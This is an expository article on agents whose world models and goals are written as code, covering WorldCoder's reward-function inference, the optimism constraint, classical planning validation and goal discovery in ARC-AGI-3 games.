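# Agent goals as conditions on the state of a program world model, and what checking plans against them assures

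## World models written as programs, and goals written as conditions on their variables

In artificial intelligence, a world model is the part of an agent that predicts how its environment will change when the agent acts. The agent can use it to simulate actions before taking them. Most world models are neural networks, but since 2024 several research groups have built agents whose world model is a computer program, usually Python code that a language model wrote and then corrected using observations of the environment. The agent's goal is also written as code, as a condition on the program's variables that is either true or false in any situation the program can represent. Before acting, the agent uses the program to search for a sequence of actions that is predicted to make the condition true at the end.

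Anyone can read a goal written as a condition on the program's variables, evaluate it on a situation they choose, and run a proposed plan through the program to see whether the plan meets it. The run shows only what happens in the program, but the agent has to act in the environment. The central question about these systems is how well results in the program predict results in the environment.

### A small world in code

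A state describes the environment at one moment, and an action is a move the agent can make. The transition function, usually written $T$, takes a state and an action and gives the next state: $T(s, a) = s'$.

MiniGrid, a suite of small grid games that researchers use to train and test agents, has a task that shows all the parts at work. As Farama's *Door Key* describes it, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and get to a green goal square. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, print one five-by-five level of this task in the form that their agent, WorldCoder, works with. Laid out as a map, with x running to the right and y running down, it looks like this:

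```
       x=0    x=1     x=2    x=3     x=4
y=0    Wall   Wall    Wall   Wall    Wall
y=1    Wall   empty   Wall   empty   Wall
y=2    Wall   Agent   Door   empty   Wall
y=3    Wall   Key     Wall   Goal    Wall
y=4    Wall   Wall    Wall   Wall    Wall
```

The program stores the world as a list of objects with fields, not as a map. Every object has a name and a position, and some have other fields. The agent is at (1, 2). Its direction is (0, 1), which means it faces down towards the key, and its field for what it carries is empty. The key at (1, 3) and the door at (2, 2) are both yellow, and the door's state is "locked". The goal square is at (3, 3), and the remaining eighteen objects are walls. The agent has seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens a door in front of it if the agent has the right key) and do nothing.

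A goal predicate is a function that takes a state and returns true exactly when the goal counts as reached. For this level a few lines are enough:

```python
def goal_reached(state):
    agent = next(e for e in state if e.name == "Agent")
    return any(e.name == "Goal" and (e.x, e.y) == (agent.x, agent.y)
               for e in state)
```

The function finds the agent in the list and returns true if a goal square has the same coordinates. On the starting state it returns false, because the agent is at (1, 2) and the square is at (3, 3). The last part, the planner, searches for actions that lead to a state where the predicate is true. Here seven actions are enough: pick up the key, turn left to face the door, toggle it open, move forward twice, turn right, move forward. A different goal needs a new predicate but the same transition function. For "open the door", another of the missions that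 Tang and colleagues set, the predicate tests whether the door's state field is "open".

Many of these systems come out of reinforcement learning, where a goal is usually expressed as a reward, a number that the agent receives after each transition and tries to accumulate. MiniGrid gives a reward of 0 for failure and, for success, a reward that falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent uses up its allowed steps. WorldCoder therefore uses a goal-conditioned reward function instead of a predicate. The function takes a goal stated in English and returns, for each transition, a reward and a flag for whether the episode is over. The goal counts as reached when the reward is positive and the flag is true. A language model writes the function and revises it as the agent gains experience. Such a function is mostly equivalent to a predicate, since any predicate can be turned into a reward function that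 returns 1 and ends the episode when the next state satisfies the predicate. A reward function can express somewhat more, because it also has access to the action and the previous state.

Other groups divide the code differently. Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) arrived at the idea independently of Tang and colleagues. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, they use a single `step` function that returns the next state, the reward and the end-of-episode flag. Two systems from 2026 play ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without stated rules or goals. *Tycho* (2026) has four functions, which set up a starting state, advance it, draw it as a grid, and classify it as ongoing, complete or lost. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has two, `step` and `goal_reached`, and its state is the picture itself, a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells.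 `goal_reached` is a goal predicate in the sense above.

### Programs, neural networks and imagined outcomes

In a neural world model, a trained network serves as the transition function. Its state is often a latent vector, a list of numbers that is meaningful only as input to the network's later layers. No entry in the vector represents the door, so writing a condition on the door's state requires first training something to read that state from the vector. Networks of this kind also need a lot of experience. Tang and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning took more than a million steps to learn two-box levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, while WorldCoder built a usable program from its first 50 actions. This was partly because the language model's training data certainly included Sokoban. Tang and colleagues therefore added a nonstandard rule, teleporters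 that stop working when a box blocks them, and WorldCoder learned that too.

A planner can also ask a language model directly what would happen next, without using a program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based world models, distinguishes the two approaches by what computes the transition. Either the language model computes it afresh at every step, or the language model writes code that computes it. Searching with code takes far less computation, which matters because a planner may need thousands of predictions. Dainese and colleagues found that their programs ran four to six orders of magnitude faster than language model queries. WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens, at a cost of $15, to write its Sokoban program, and could then act indefinitely without another query.

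Errors also accumulate. If each predicted step is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, all $t$ steps of a run are right with probability $(1-\epsilon)^t$. Li and colleagues cite language models that, after training on recorded transitions, predict about 99% of single steps correctly in structured text environments. At that rate, about 82% of twenty-step runs would be entirely correct. Without such training, accuracy can fall much faster. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on three small worlds with known rules, one of them a simulation of a software team's backlog. Programs that a language model wrote once, and that passed a set of automatic checks, matched the true rules on all 24 twenty-step runs. A language model predicting state by state made at least one mistake in every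 run.

That result depends on programs that came from a written statement of the rules, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have. Code removes the random drift of a predictor that is nearly right at each step, but if one of a program's rules is wrong, the program will make the same wrong prediction every time that rule applies.

Code also suits some environments much better than others. Li and colleagues consider it the natural choice for game rules, software interfaces and anything else with fixed, expressible dynamics, but a poor one where prediction depends on common sense or on the many uncommon things websites do. Dainese and colleagues found a similar split. Their programs written by GPT-4 Turbo had an average prediction accuracy of 0.91 in environments with discrete actions and 0.40 in those with continuous actions, many of them physics simulations. Newer language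 models write much better code, but better code would not remove another limitation of both 2024 systems. They assume that the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Goals in classical planning

Writing a goal as a condition on a symbolic state is much older than language models. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a Stanford Research Institute robot that had to move around rooms and rearrange objects. A state in STRIPS is a set of logical statements, which Nilsson and Fikes call a "world model", a term that may confuse modern readers. The goal is a logical formula. For example, "Push a box to place b" becomes $\exists u\,(\mathrm{BOX}(u) \wedge \mathrm{AT}(u, b))$, which means that some box is at b. The system searches for a sequence of operators that produces a state in which a theorem prover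 can prove the formula.

Each operator has a precondition, which must hold before it applies, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. Statements on neither list stay the same. A planner applies an operator by copying the old state and editing the copy. Half a century later, WorldCoder's Python transition function does the same, copying the list of objects and then changing only the fields that the action affects. Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished the operator, which planning applies to descriptions, from the routine that physically moves the robot.

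In 1998 the committee of a planning competition gave the field a common notation. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, the manual for the Planning Domain Definition Language, set out to express what they call the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, the possible actions and their effects. Their first example concerns a briefcase. At home there are a dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside, and the owner wants the dictionary and the briefcase at the office but the paycheck at home. The goal is a conjunction of three facts:

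```
(and (at B office) (at D office) (at P home))
```

Suppose a planner proposes to put the dictionary in the briefcase and carry the briefcase to the office. The domain's rules say that everything inside the briefcase moves with it. Afterward, the first two facts hold but the third does not, because the paycheck has gone to the office as well. Taking the paycheck out first repairs the plan. We can check all this by applying the actions' effects in order and looking at the final state, without carrying out the plan or knowing how the planner came up with it.

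This is also the official definition. For Ghallab and colleagues, a solution is a series of actions that is feasible from the initial situation and leaves the goal true in the situation that results. The University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* put the same thing in terms of sets: there is a set of goal states $S_g$, and a plan $\pi$ solves the problem if running it from the initial state $s_0$ ends inside that set. A goal predicate $g$ is simply the test for membership, so the condition reads

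$$g(T(s_0, \pi)) = \text{true},$$

where $T(s_0, \pi)$ is the state after the whole plan. The program world models differ in one small respect. In classical planning an action whose precondition fails makes the plan invalid, whereas in code like WorldCoder's the usual convention is that an impossible action leaves the state unchanged and the simulation carries on.

The definition is exact enough for a program to apply. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, presented VAL, a program that determines whether a plan is valid. They credit the 2002 planning competition with fixing the meaning of the language, which established a shared understanding of what a valid plan is. VAL covers a later version of PDDL in which actions take time and quantities change continuously, so checking a plan is harder than in the briefcase example, but the result is still a judgment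 of whether the plan is valid.

### When the model is a guess

VAL checks a plan against a domain file, and in a competition that file defines the whole world, with no separate real environment for it to match. Daniel Schwartz asked on the mailing list of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, for a tool to simulate the execution of plans. The planning researcher Robert Goldman answered that many exist for cases that meet the usual assumptions of a static environment, perfect action models and complete information (Schwartz, 2025, *Plan Simulator*).

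An agent that learns its model gives up the second assumption and often the others. Its transition function is a hypothesis that fits its experience so far, so the check relies on a model that may be wrong. Tang and colleagues print the door-and-key level beside an early draft of WorldCoder's program in which turning left and right are the only actions with any effect. When the seven-action plan is run through that draft, the agent turns left, turns back to the right, and ends in the state where it began, with the key still on the floor. The goal predicate returns false, so the check rejects a good plan. Conversely, a draft in which agents can walk through locked doors would let a useless plan pass.

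It helps to mark the guesses. What the agent actually evaluates is

$$\hat{g}(\hat{T}(\hat{s}_0, \pi)) = \text{true},$$

with a hat on everything that someone, or some program, has written down in place of the thing itself. There are three hats, and each is a link that can break. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that come with quantitative safety guarantees, makes a related division into a world model, a specification and a verifier, and defines its guarantee as one that holds with respect to the world model. Schwoebel and colleagues point out that even a program with exactly the right dynamics leaves room for error in the specification and in perception.

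The first link is between the predicate and the intention behind it. MiniGrid's mission for this level is to use the key to open the door and then get to the goal, but the predicate above mentions neither key nor door. The omission is harmless here because the locked door is the only gap in the wall between the agent and the goal square. If the wall had a second gap, the predicate would also accept a plan that never used the key.

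The second link connects the transition function to the environment. This is the link that fails in the draft with only turning. It is also the only one of the three that the agent tests every time it acts, because each action produces a real next state to compare with the predicted one.

The third runs from the recorded state to the world. An agent in MiniGrid ordinarily observes a seven-by-seven window of tiles, with three numbers for each tile, rather than a list of objects. For a door, the third number is 0 if it is open, 1 if it is closed and 2 if it is locked. Software has to turn those numbers into `Door(2, 2, color=yellow, state=locked)`. If it reads a 2 as a 1, the simulation starts from a door that needs no key, and even a perfect transition function will compute its predictions from that wrong state. The translation is easy to get right in a grid game, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge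 that their method needs symbolic, discrete states while the real world is "messy and continuous". The remedy they mention first, a pretrained object detector, is a learned component that can also be wrong.

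## How WorldCoder infers a goal function from an instruction

WorldCoder receives its goal as an English sentence, such as "pick up the yellow box", and a language model turns the sentence into code. The agent can test whether the code fits the rewards it has received so far and whether its world model contains some way to reach the goal. Neither test compares the code with the meaning of the sentence, so a mistranslation can pass both.

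### One set of dynamics, many goals

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states $S$, actions $A$, a transition function $T$, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Tang and colleagues use a contextual version of this. There is a set $C$ of contexts, which here are instructions, and each instruction $c$ selects its own decision process:

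$$M(c) = (S, A, T, R_c, \gamma).$$

Only the reward function depends on the instruction, which is written as the subscript $c$. "Open the door" and "pick up the red box" have the same states, actions and rules about what keys do to doors, and differ only in which transitions earn a reward. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal.

WorldCoder learns a program for each of the two unknown parts:

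$$\hat{T}: S \times A \to S, \qquad \hat{R}: C \to (S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R} \times \{0,1\}).$$

The second expression is the goal-conditioned reward function. Given an instruction, $\hat{R}$ returns a function that maps each transition to a reward and a `done` flag, so $\hat{R}(\text{"open the door"})$ is a Python function.

Once the dynamics are right, a new task needs only a new reward function, which Tang and colleagues expect to obtain with at most one language model query.

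### Two constraints on the code

After every action the agent stores a record $(s, a, r, s', c, d)$, where $r$ is the reward it received and $d$ is the flag. It also stores the initial state $s_0$ and the instruction of every episode. With $D$ for the set of records, the code must satisfy

$$\phi_1:\quad \forall (s,a,r,s',c,d) \in D:\ \ \hat{T}(s,a) = s' \ \wedge\ \hat{R}(c)(s,a,s') = (r,d).$$

Replay consistency requires the program to reproduce every next state, reward and flag when the agent runs it on everything the agent has experienced. Any record the program gets wrong is a counterexample.

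The other requirement is the optimism constraint:

$$\phi_2:\quad \exists\, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_\ell, s_\ell:\ \ \forall i \le \ell:\ \hat{T}(s_{i-1}, a_i) = s_i \ \wedge\ \exists r > 0:\ \hat{R}(c)(s_{\ell-1}, a_\ell, s_\ell) = (r, 1).$$

According to the program, some sequence of actions must lead from the initial state to a transition with a positive reward and the flag set. The name comes from a principle in reinforcement learning that when several models fit the data equally well, the agent should act on one in which success is possible. The agent will then either succeed or find out where the model is wrong.

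Replay consistency alone would not produce a usable goal. In a game that rewards only success, every record before the first success has a reward of zero. A function that returns zero for every transition fits those records but gives the planner no rewarding state to search for.

The optimism constraint excludes that function, but it is also very permissive. When an instruction is new, $D$ has no records for it, so $\phi_1$ places no restriction on $\hat{R}(c)$. A function that returned a reward of 1 and a set flag for every transition would satisfy both constraints until the agent's first action. The first draft therefore resembles the instruction because of the language model's ability to interpret English and any examples in the prompt.

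To find code that meets the constraints, WorldCoder gives the language model seven randomly chosen records and a template. When the resulting draft fails, the next prompt contains the draft, a counterexample and some records that the draft got right, and asks for a repair. A separate algorithm, REx, chooses which draft to repair next, giving preference to drafts that have had few repairs and to those with a high score

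$$h = \frac{n_1 + [\phi_1]\, n_2}{|D| + |D_{sc}|}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of records the draft reproduces, $n_2$ is the number of stored episode starts from which the goal is reachable, and $|D_{sc}|$ is the total number of stored starts. The factor $[\phi_1]$ is 1 if the draft reproduces all the records and 0 otherwise, so $n_2$ adds to the score only when the draft reproduces every record. With 40 records and 4 starts, a draft that reproduces 39 records and makes the goal reachable from all four starts scores 39/44, or 0.89. A draft that reproduces all 40 records but makes the goal reachable from none of the starts scores 40/44, or 0.91.

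The agent begins with at least ten random actions. From then on, it checks both constraints before each action and has the code rewritten if either fails. It then takes the next action in its plan, except that 5% of the time it acts at random. *CASSANDRA* (2026), which adapts WorldCoder for comparison, describes the same two triggers for a rewrite: the planner finds no plan, or the program contradicts a record. The later system Twin separates the two requirements. Skoutnev and colleagues explain that its program must reproduce the records before the agent may act on it, while planning and goal discovery handle reachability.

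### What happens when an instruction is new

Suppose the agent has already learned to pick up grey, purple and green boxes, and the next episode's instruction is "pick up the yellow box". $\hat{R}$ has no function for this sentence, so no path in the model leads to a reward, and $\phi_2$ fails. WorldCoder responds by retrieving reward functions from earlier missions and placing them in a prompt as examples. Tang and colleagues print the prompt for exactly this case. Without comments and unused lines, its function for the purple box amounts to this:

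```python
def reward_func(state, action, next_state):
    held = get_entities_by_name(next_state, "Agent")[0].carrying
    if isinstance(held, Box) and held.color == "purple":
        return 1.0, True
    return 0.0, False
```

The prompt asks the language model to work out when the new function should return a positive reward and when it should set the flag, and then to write the function. The functions for grey and green differ only in the colour, so the model need only replace one word. The method assumes, as Tang and colleagues state, that similar goals have similar reward structures. The examples help much less when an instruction is unlike any earlier one.

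The planner then searches for a path to the new goal. If it finds one, the agent starts to act. If it does not, WorldCoder sends the language model a different prompt containing both functions, the mission, the initial state, the list of valid actions and the test for success, `reward > 0 and done`. The model has to explain why the mission cannot be achieved, identify the subgoals it involves, and say what in the code is missing or wrong.

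The printed example of this repair prompt uses the five-by-five level with the key and the locked door. Its reward function, again condensed, is:

```python
def reward_func(state, action, next_state):
    done = agent_is_on_goal_square(next_state)
    if set(state) == set(next_state):
        reward = 0.0        # nothing changed
    elif action in ("turn left", "turn right"):
        reward = 0.0
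    else:
        reward = 0.0        # to be modified later
    return reward, done
```

The flag is correct because it becomes true when the agent stands on the goal square. But the reward is zero in every branch, so the test for success can never be met. The transition function is the early draft in which only the two turns have any effect, so the goal would still be unreachable if only one of the two functions were corrected.

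A failure of $\phi_2$ does not identify which function is wrong, and the language model can change both. This usually helps, because an early world model lacks many rules, but it also allows bad repairs. For example, if a reward function wrongly required the agent to stand on the same square as the box, the language model could satisfy the constraint by letting agents walk onto boxes, as long as no record yet showed a box stopping an agent.

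### From a first guess to a working goal

Tang and colleagues also print the successive drafts from one complete run. The environment is UnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. In this run the box is green. The agent starts with no code at all and explores at random, and at first the only actions with any effect are the two turns. The language model writes a transition function that covers turning and guesses a reward function from the text of the mission. With helper names in place of its longer expressions, the guess is:

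```python
def reward_func(state, action, next_state):
    if state == next_state:
        return 0.0, False
    if distance_to_box(next_state) < distance_to_box(state):
        return 1.0, False
    if only_turned(state, next_state):
        return 0.0, False
    if held(next_state) and held(next_state).color == "green":
        return 100.0, True
    return -0.01, False
```

This reproduces every record, because they are all turns or actions without effect, with a reward of zero. The reward for approaching the box comes without the flag, so approaching does not count as reaching the goal. The test for carrying something green is close to the right condition but has two faults. It does not require the green object to be a box, so a green key would count. The original code also looks up the first box in the next state before it tests what the agent is holding. Objects disappear from the list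 when the agent picks them up, so in a level with a single box the lookup would cause an error when the agent reaches the goal by picking up that box.

Since the agent can only turn in this draft, the goal is unreachable and $\phi_2$ fails. The language model rewrites both functions. The new reward function is the one shown above for the purple box with "green" in place of "purple", apart from minor differences in style. It is correct, and it stays unchanged for the rest of the run, while the transition function goes through several more rounds:

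| What the program allowed | What the agent tried | What the language model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Moving onto any square without a wall | Walking through the locked door | Locked doors block movement |
| Picking up an object on the agent's own square | Stepping onto the key | Objects block movement, and the agent can pick up what is in front of it |
| Unlocking the door with the key | Toggling the door | The door must be in front of the agent, and its state becomes "open", not "unlocked" |
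| Picking up the box while holding the key | Exactly that | The agent can carry one object at a time and must drop the key first |

Each row begins with a rule that the language model invented because the goal was otherwise unreachable. The agent acted on that rule, and the rule was corrected using the record of what happened. With the optimism constraint, WorldCoder learned this environment from scratch in no more than 100 actions. Without the constraint, it failed. PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, also failed after 300 million actions.

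The run is good evidence that the constraint guides exploration well. It is weaker evidence that the constraint repairs goals, because the reward function was right from its second draft and all the later work went into the dynamics. Exploration can even lead to a reward function that doesn't match the instruction. Tang and colleagues explain that when the mission is to open a door with a key, and the agent has not yet received any reward, the constraint may favour a function that rewards touching the key. Treating this as the goal gets the agent to the key, but anyone who reads the code at that stage to learn how the agent interprets its instruction will find a temporary target instead.

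### Which wrong goals the reachability test can catch

The constraint $\phi_2$ uses only the program's own reward function and dynamics, not the true reward function $R_c$. It fails only if no path under those dynamics leads to reward, so it can reveal an error in the goal only when the error makes the goal unreachable in the model.

Suppose the instruction is "open the door" and the transition function correctly sets the door's state to "open". The language model could still get the goal wrong in several ways.

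- It tests whether the state is "unlocked". No action ever produces that value, so the planner finds no path, $\phi_2$ fails, and the repair prompt gives the language model a chance to notice the mismatch. The agent has not yet acted on the wrong goal.
- It tests whether the agent is next to the door. This is easy to achieve, so the planner finds a path and $\phi_2$ holds. The agent walks to the door and receives no reward, although $\hat{R}$ predicted one. The new record is a counterexample, $\phi_1$ fails, and only now does the function get revised.
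- It tests whether the door is open and the agent has gone through it. This is also reachable. On the way, the agent opens the door and the environment ends the episode with a reward, earlier than $\hat{R}$ predicted. Again the record exposes the error.
- It tests whether any door is open, in levels that have only one door. The function agrees with the environment on every transition the agent will ever see there, so neither constraint fails. The mistake becomes visible only in a level with a second door that does not count.

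With correct dynamics, $\phi_2$ would have failed for the first guess in the UnlockPickup run in a level with a single box and a key of another colour, because the faulty lookup would have made the goal unreachable. If the level had contained a green key, $\phi_2$ would have held, and the agent would have gone for the key.

So the agent keeps a wrong but reachable goal until a predicted reward doesn't arrive or an unpredicted one does. It therefore makes at least one real attempt at the wrong goal, which matters little in a grid game. Tang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of actions the agent needs to succeed, under assumptions that include a deterministic environment and a perfect planner. The correction also requires an environment that gives rewards consistently, since $\phi_1$ requires predicted and observed rewards to match exactly. The comparison in *CASSANDRA* did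 not use WorldCoder to learn rewards, because the reward there was a profit that varied at random.

### The 2024 experiments

Tang and colleagues presented WorldCoder at NeurIPS 2024. They got their results with GPT-4, allowing the agent at most 50 requests to the model for each program it had to write.

The main test of new instructions is a curriculum of five MiniGrid environments. The agent first has to get to a green square in an empty room, then use a key to open a door and get to the goal, then just open a door, then fetch an object such as a green ball, and finally complete UnlockPickup. The step from the second environment to the third tests goal inference alone, because doors and keys work as before and only the instruction is new. WorldCoder could follow the new instruction without learning more from the environment, but only with the optimism constraint. It also needed the constraint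 to solve the harder environments when it had to learn each one from scratch.

A version called "prompt4reward" omits the reachability check. When it receives a new instruction, it prompts GPT-4 for a reward function and uses the result unchanged. This version struggled to follow new instructions, though its method should in principle be enough if the language model is reliable. It struggled even at the step from the second environment to the third, which surprised Tang and colleagues. They conclude that $\phi_2$ corrects mistakes GPT-4 makes when it writes reward functions.

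That conclusion is plausible, and by the argument above the corrected mistakes must have been ones that made the goal unreachable, such as a misnamed state or a reward that is always zero. But the comparison does not separate repairs to the reward function from repairs to the dynamics, since the repair prompt permits both. The results are also learning curves for small grids, with error bars from three random seeds, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The constraint made little difference in Sokoban, where the agent also gets a reward for each box it pushes onto a target, because random exploration found rewards soon enough.

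The more demanding test was AlfWorld, a simulated household in which a robot handles objects. Tang and colleagues used four types of task: putting an object somewhere, heating it first, cooling it first, and placing two objects. The programs grew to more than 250 lines. The agent typically solved a task in its first episode after about 20 exploratory steps, and without the optimism constraint it solved none.

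Goals in AlfWorld are more specific than in MiniGrid. For "put a hot egg in fridge", the reward function returns success only if the action was to put an egg in the fridge, the agent's hands are empty afterwards, the egg is in the fridge, and its `ishot` field is true. The function tests the action as well as the state, so a hot egg that was already in the fridge would not count.

Such tasks take many steps, and a planner that sees a reward only at the end has little to guide it. Tang and colleagues therefore added a partial reward for text overlap. The planner writes each candidate sequence of actions out as text and scores how well it matches the words of the instruction, using BM25, a formula from document search. For each word of the instruction, the score includes the factor

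$$\frac{n\,(k_1 + 1)}{n + k_1\,(1 - b + b\,|\tau| / l_D)},$$

where $n$ is how often the word occurs in the text, $|\tau|$ is the length of the text, $l_D$ is the average length, and the constants are $k_1 = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$. For a text of average length, the factor is 1 if the word occurs once, about 1.4 if it occurs twice, and about 2.2 if it occurs ten times. This flattening turned out to matter. With a score that grew in proportion to $n$, the planner got stuck on long sequences that picked up the alarm clock and went to the desk over and over, because each repetition added matching words. The overlap score only steers the search, and the reward function still decides whether a sequence reaches the goal. The AlfWorld results therefore depend on a hint that researchers designed, although the hint is the same for every task.

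Episodes after the first successes led to small corrections in the code, which Tang and colleagues mark on their learning curves. Most concern the dynamics, such as the rule that the robot cannot take something out of a closed container. One is labeled "reward-correction". Tang and colleagues do not describe the error, but the timing of the correction fits a goal function that was good enough to plan with and that experience later contradicted.

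### The 2026 rerun

Two years later, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, tested WorldCoder again with a newer language model, GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort. They chose a comparatively weak model so that the tasks would not be too easy. OPINE-World is their own extension of WorldCoder. It writes the goal explicitly as a predicate $\hat{G}$ that is 0 or 1, and derives the reward from it:

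$$\hat{R}(s, a, s') = r^0 + (r^+ - r^0)\,\hat{G}(s, a, s'),$$

where $r^+$ is the reward for success and $r^0$ the reward otherwise. Both systems received the same description of the state and the same mission in words, followed WorldCoder's curriculum, and had six runs each, with up to 24 hours of processor time for planning in each run. The table gives the number of actions taken as a multiple of the shortest possible plan, so 1.00 is perfect.

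| Environment | WorldCoder, first episode | WorldCoder, solved episodes | OPINE-World, first episode | OPINE-World, solved episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3.33 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| DoorKey | 2.45 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| Unlock | 2.13 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Fetch | 3.93 | 1.59 | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| UnlockPickup | planner timed out | – | 1.25 | 1.31 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | not reached | – | 1.53 | 1.60 |
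| Sokoban, 2 boxes | 7.83 | 1.41 | 3.11 | 1.23 |
| Sokoban, 3 boxes | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

WorldCoder solved the first four MiniGrid environments, including Unlock, where the instruction is new but the dynamics are familiar. Its goal functions were evidently good enough there, though its first attempt took about twice as many actions as necessary. The rerun did not include the prompt4reward version, so it does not show how much the optimism constraint still contributes when a newer language model writes the reward function.

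WorldCoder's failure on UnlockPickup is surprising because it had learned that environment within 100 actions in 2024. Courtis and colleagues attribute the failure to the planner, which lacked heuristics suited to the task and so found no path to a reward within its time limit. The planner also eventually ran out of time in three-box Sokoban, although scores were good on the episodes it solved. The choice of planner may explain part of the difference from 2024. Tang and colleagues used value iteration, which computes how good each state is, in simple domains and a tree search in complex ones. Courtis and colleagues describe WorldCoder's planner as a tree search throughout.

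The failure also shows a limit in how the agent checks the optimism constraint. The constraint requires that a path to the goal exist in the model, but the agent can establish only that its planner found one within a given amount of computation. If the search runs out of time, the agent can't tell whether the goal is unreachable or the planner needed longer. WorldCoder treats the goal as unreachable and asks the language model what is wrong with the code, even if the goal function and the program are both correct.

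## Inferring a goal that no one has stated

WorldCoder starts from an instruction, but the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 come without one, so an agent has to work out from the game itself what its goal predicate should test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games of at least six levels each, in which the player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what completes a level. The Foundation wants to test, among other things, whether an agent can identify desirable future states by itself, so the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", which would hint at what to aim for. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial and is easy enough that random play sometimes completes it.

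To score an agent on a level, the human action count is divided by the agent's own and the result is squared, up to a cap. An agent that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, so an agent with a program world model can simulate thousands of moves without penalty, but every real attempt at a wrong goal lowers its score.

### Much evidence about the rules, little about the goal

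Every action in such a game tests the transition function, but evidence about the goal is much rarer. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) point out in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that the only feedback comes when the player meets the unknown condition and the game moves on to the next level. In their runs of Twin on the 25 public games, Skoutnev and colleagues counted 11,557 examples of what an action does and 179 completed levels, or about 65 to 1.

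An action that doesn't complete the level is also evidence, since it shows that the resulting frame doesn't satisfy the goal. But a long list of unfinished boards rules out very few possible goals, because these boards would count as unfinished under most of them.

The games also never show the winning frame, which would be the most useful one for inferring the goal. When an action completes a level, the game shows the opening board of the next level instead of the finished board, so the agent has to compute the winning frame with its own transition function. If the function mispredicts the last move, the agent's only positive example is wrong too.

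### How Twin looks for a goal

At the start of a game, Twin's `goal_reached` returns false on every frame, so the planner has no target. Skoutnev and colleagues, who published the system in August 2026, solve this with a procedure they call goal discovery. Goal discovery begins once the program reproduces every recorded transition and the planner still finds no route to a goal.

First, Twin searches its program for states that look like progress. This is the same breadth-first search that it uses for planning, which tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on. Without a goal to stop at, it looks up to 14 actions ahead and examines up to 30,000 states, compared with 8 actions and 20,000 states in ordinary planning. The harness, which is the fixed software around the language model, compares each state with the starting frame and looks for five signs:

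- a colour disappears from the grid, as it might when the player has used something up;
- a new colour appears, as it might when something unlocks;
- at least five cells change inside one compact area while the rest stays the same;
- more than a quarter of all cells change at once;
- failing these, the state differs more from the starting frame than any other the search reached.

The harness keeps the strongest example of each sign and gives priority to shorter paths. None of the signs refers to a particular game, but using them assumes that success comes with a visible change.

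The language model then rewrites `goal_reached` to describe the most noticeable change in the top candidate. This tentative predicate, called a goal hypothesis, gives the planner a target. It must pass two tests before the agent takes any actions toward it. It must return false on every frame in the log, and its candidate state must not be one that the agent has already reached without completing the level. The log never contains winning frames, so a predicate that returns true on a logged frame has mistaken a known non-goal for a goal. The harness in the released software rejects any predicate that fails this first test, but in the runs that Skoutnev and colleagues report, the test was only an instruction in the language model's prompt.

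The planner then finds the shortest route to a state where the predicate is true, so that testing it takes the fewest actions. The agent follows the route one action at a time and stops if a frame differs from the prediction. The test can end in three ways.

If the level ends, the agent has a positive example. The language model updates the predicate so that it accepts the predicted final state and rejects the logged frames. This shows that the hypothesis was true of one winning state, which is much less than showing that it is the winning condition. In the game ft09, for example, the player clicks on tiles to change their colours, and a symbol in the middle of each card encodes the colours that the surrounding tiles should have. Twin completed the first level in four actions. Then the second level appeared, and the predicate returned true on its unsolved opening board. Skoutnev and colleagues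 print the code before and after the repair, which amounts to this:

```python
# before the first level ended
def goal_reached(grid):
    card = parse(grid)
    target = desired_pattern(card)
    return target is not None and all(
        card.colors[pos] == target[pos]
        for pos in card.outer_positions)

# after the first level ended
def goal_reached(grid):
    board = parse(grid)
    return (len(board.constraints) > 0
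            and len(board.palette) == 2
            and not mismatches(board))
```

The earlier version described one finished board. The later one required that no tile on the board violate any symbol, which can also apply to boards with several overlapping cards. This version was still too narrow because it required exactly two colours, whereas the final program requires at least two.

If the agent reaches the predicted state exactly and the level continues, the error is in the goal hypothesis, not the transition function, since every frame matched the prediction. Twin then permanently excludes that state and tries the next candidate. Permanent exclusion is safe only if the winning condition depends on the visible frame alone. If it also depended on a hidden timer or the order of earlier moves, a frame that didn't win the level once could win it later.

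If a prediction fails before the agent reaches a state that satisfies the hypothesized goal, the test provides no evidence about the goal hypothesis, which stays tentative. The language model uses the counterexample to repair the transition function, and the planner looks for a new route.

When the search finds no candidate, the agent tries a control or click it hasn't used before and adds the result to the log. Skoutnev and colleagues describe the whole cycle as heuristic and do not guarantee that it finds the goal.

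### Goals in words first

OPINE-World, Courtis and colleagues' extension of WorldCoder, keeps the goal both as notes in ordinary language, which can hold several candidate goals and open questions, and as the Boolean predicate $\hat{G}$. When a reward arrives or the notes change, a language model turns the notes into a limited set of true-or-false requirements on the objects that the program has identified in the picture.

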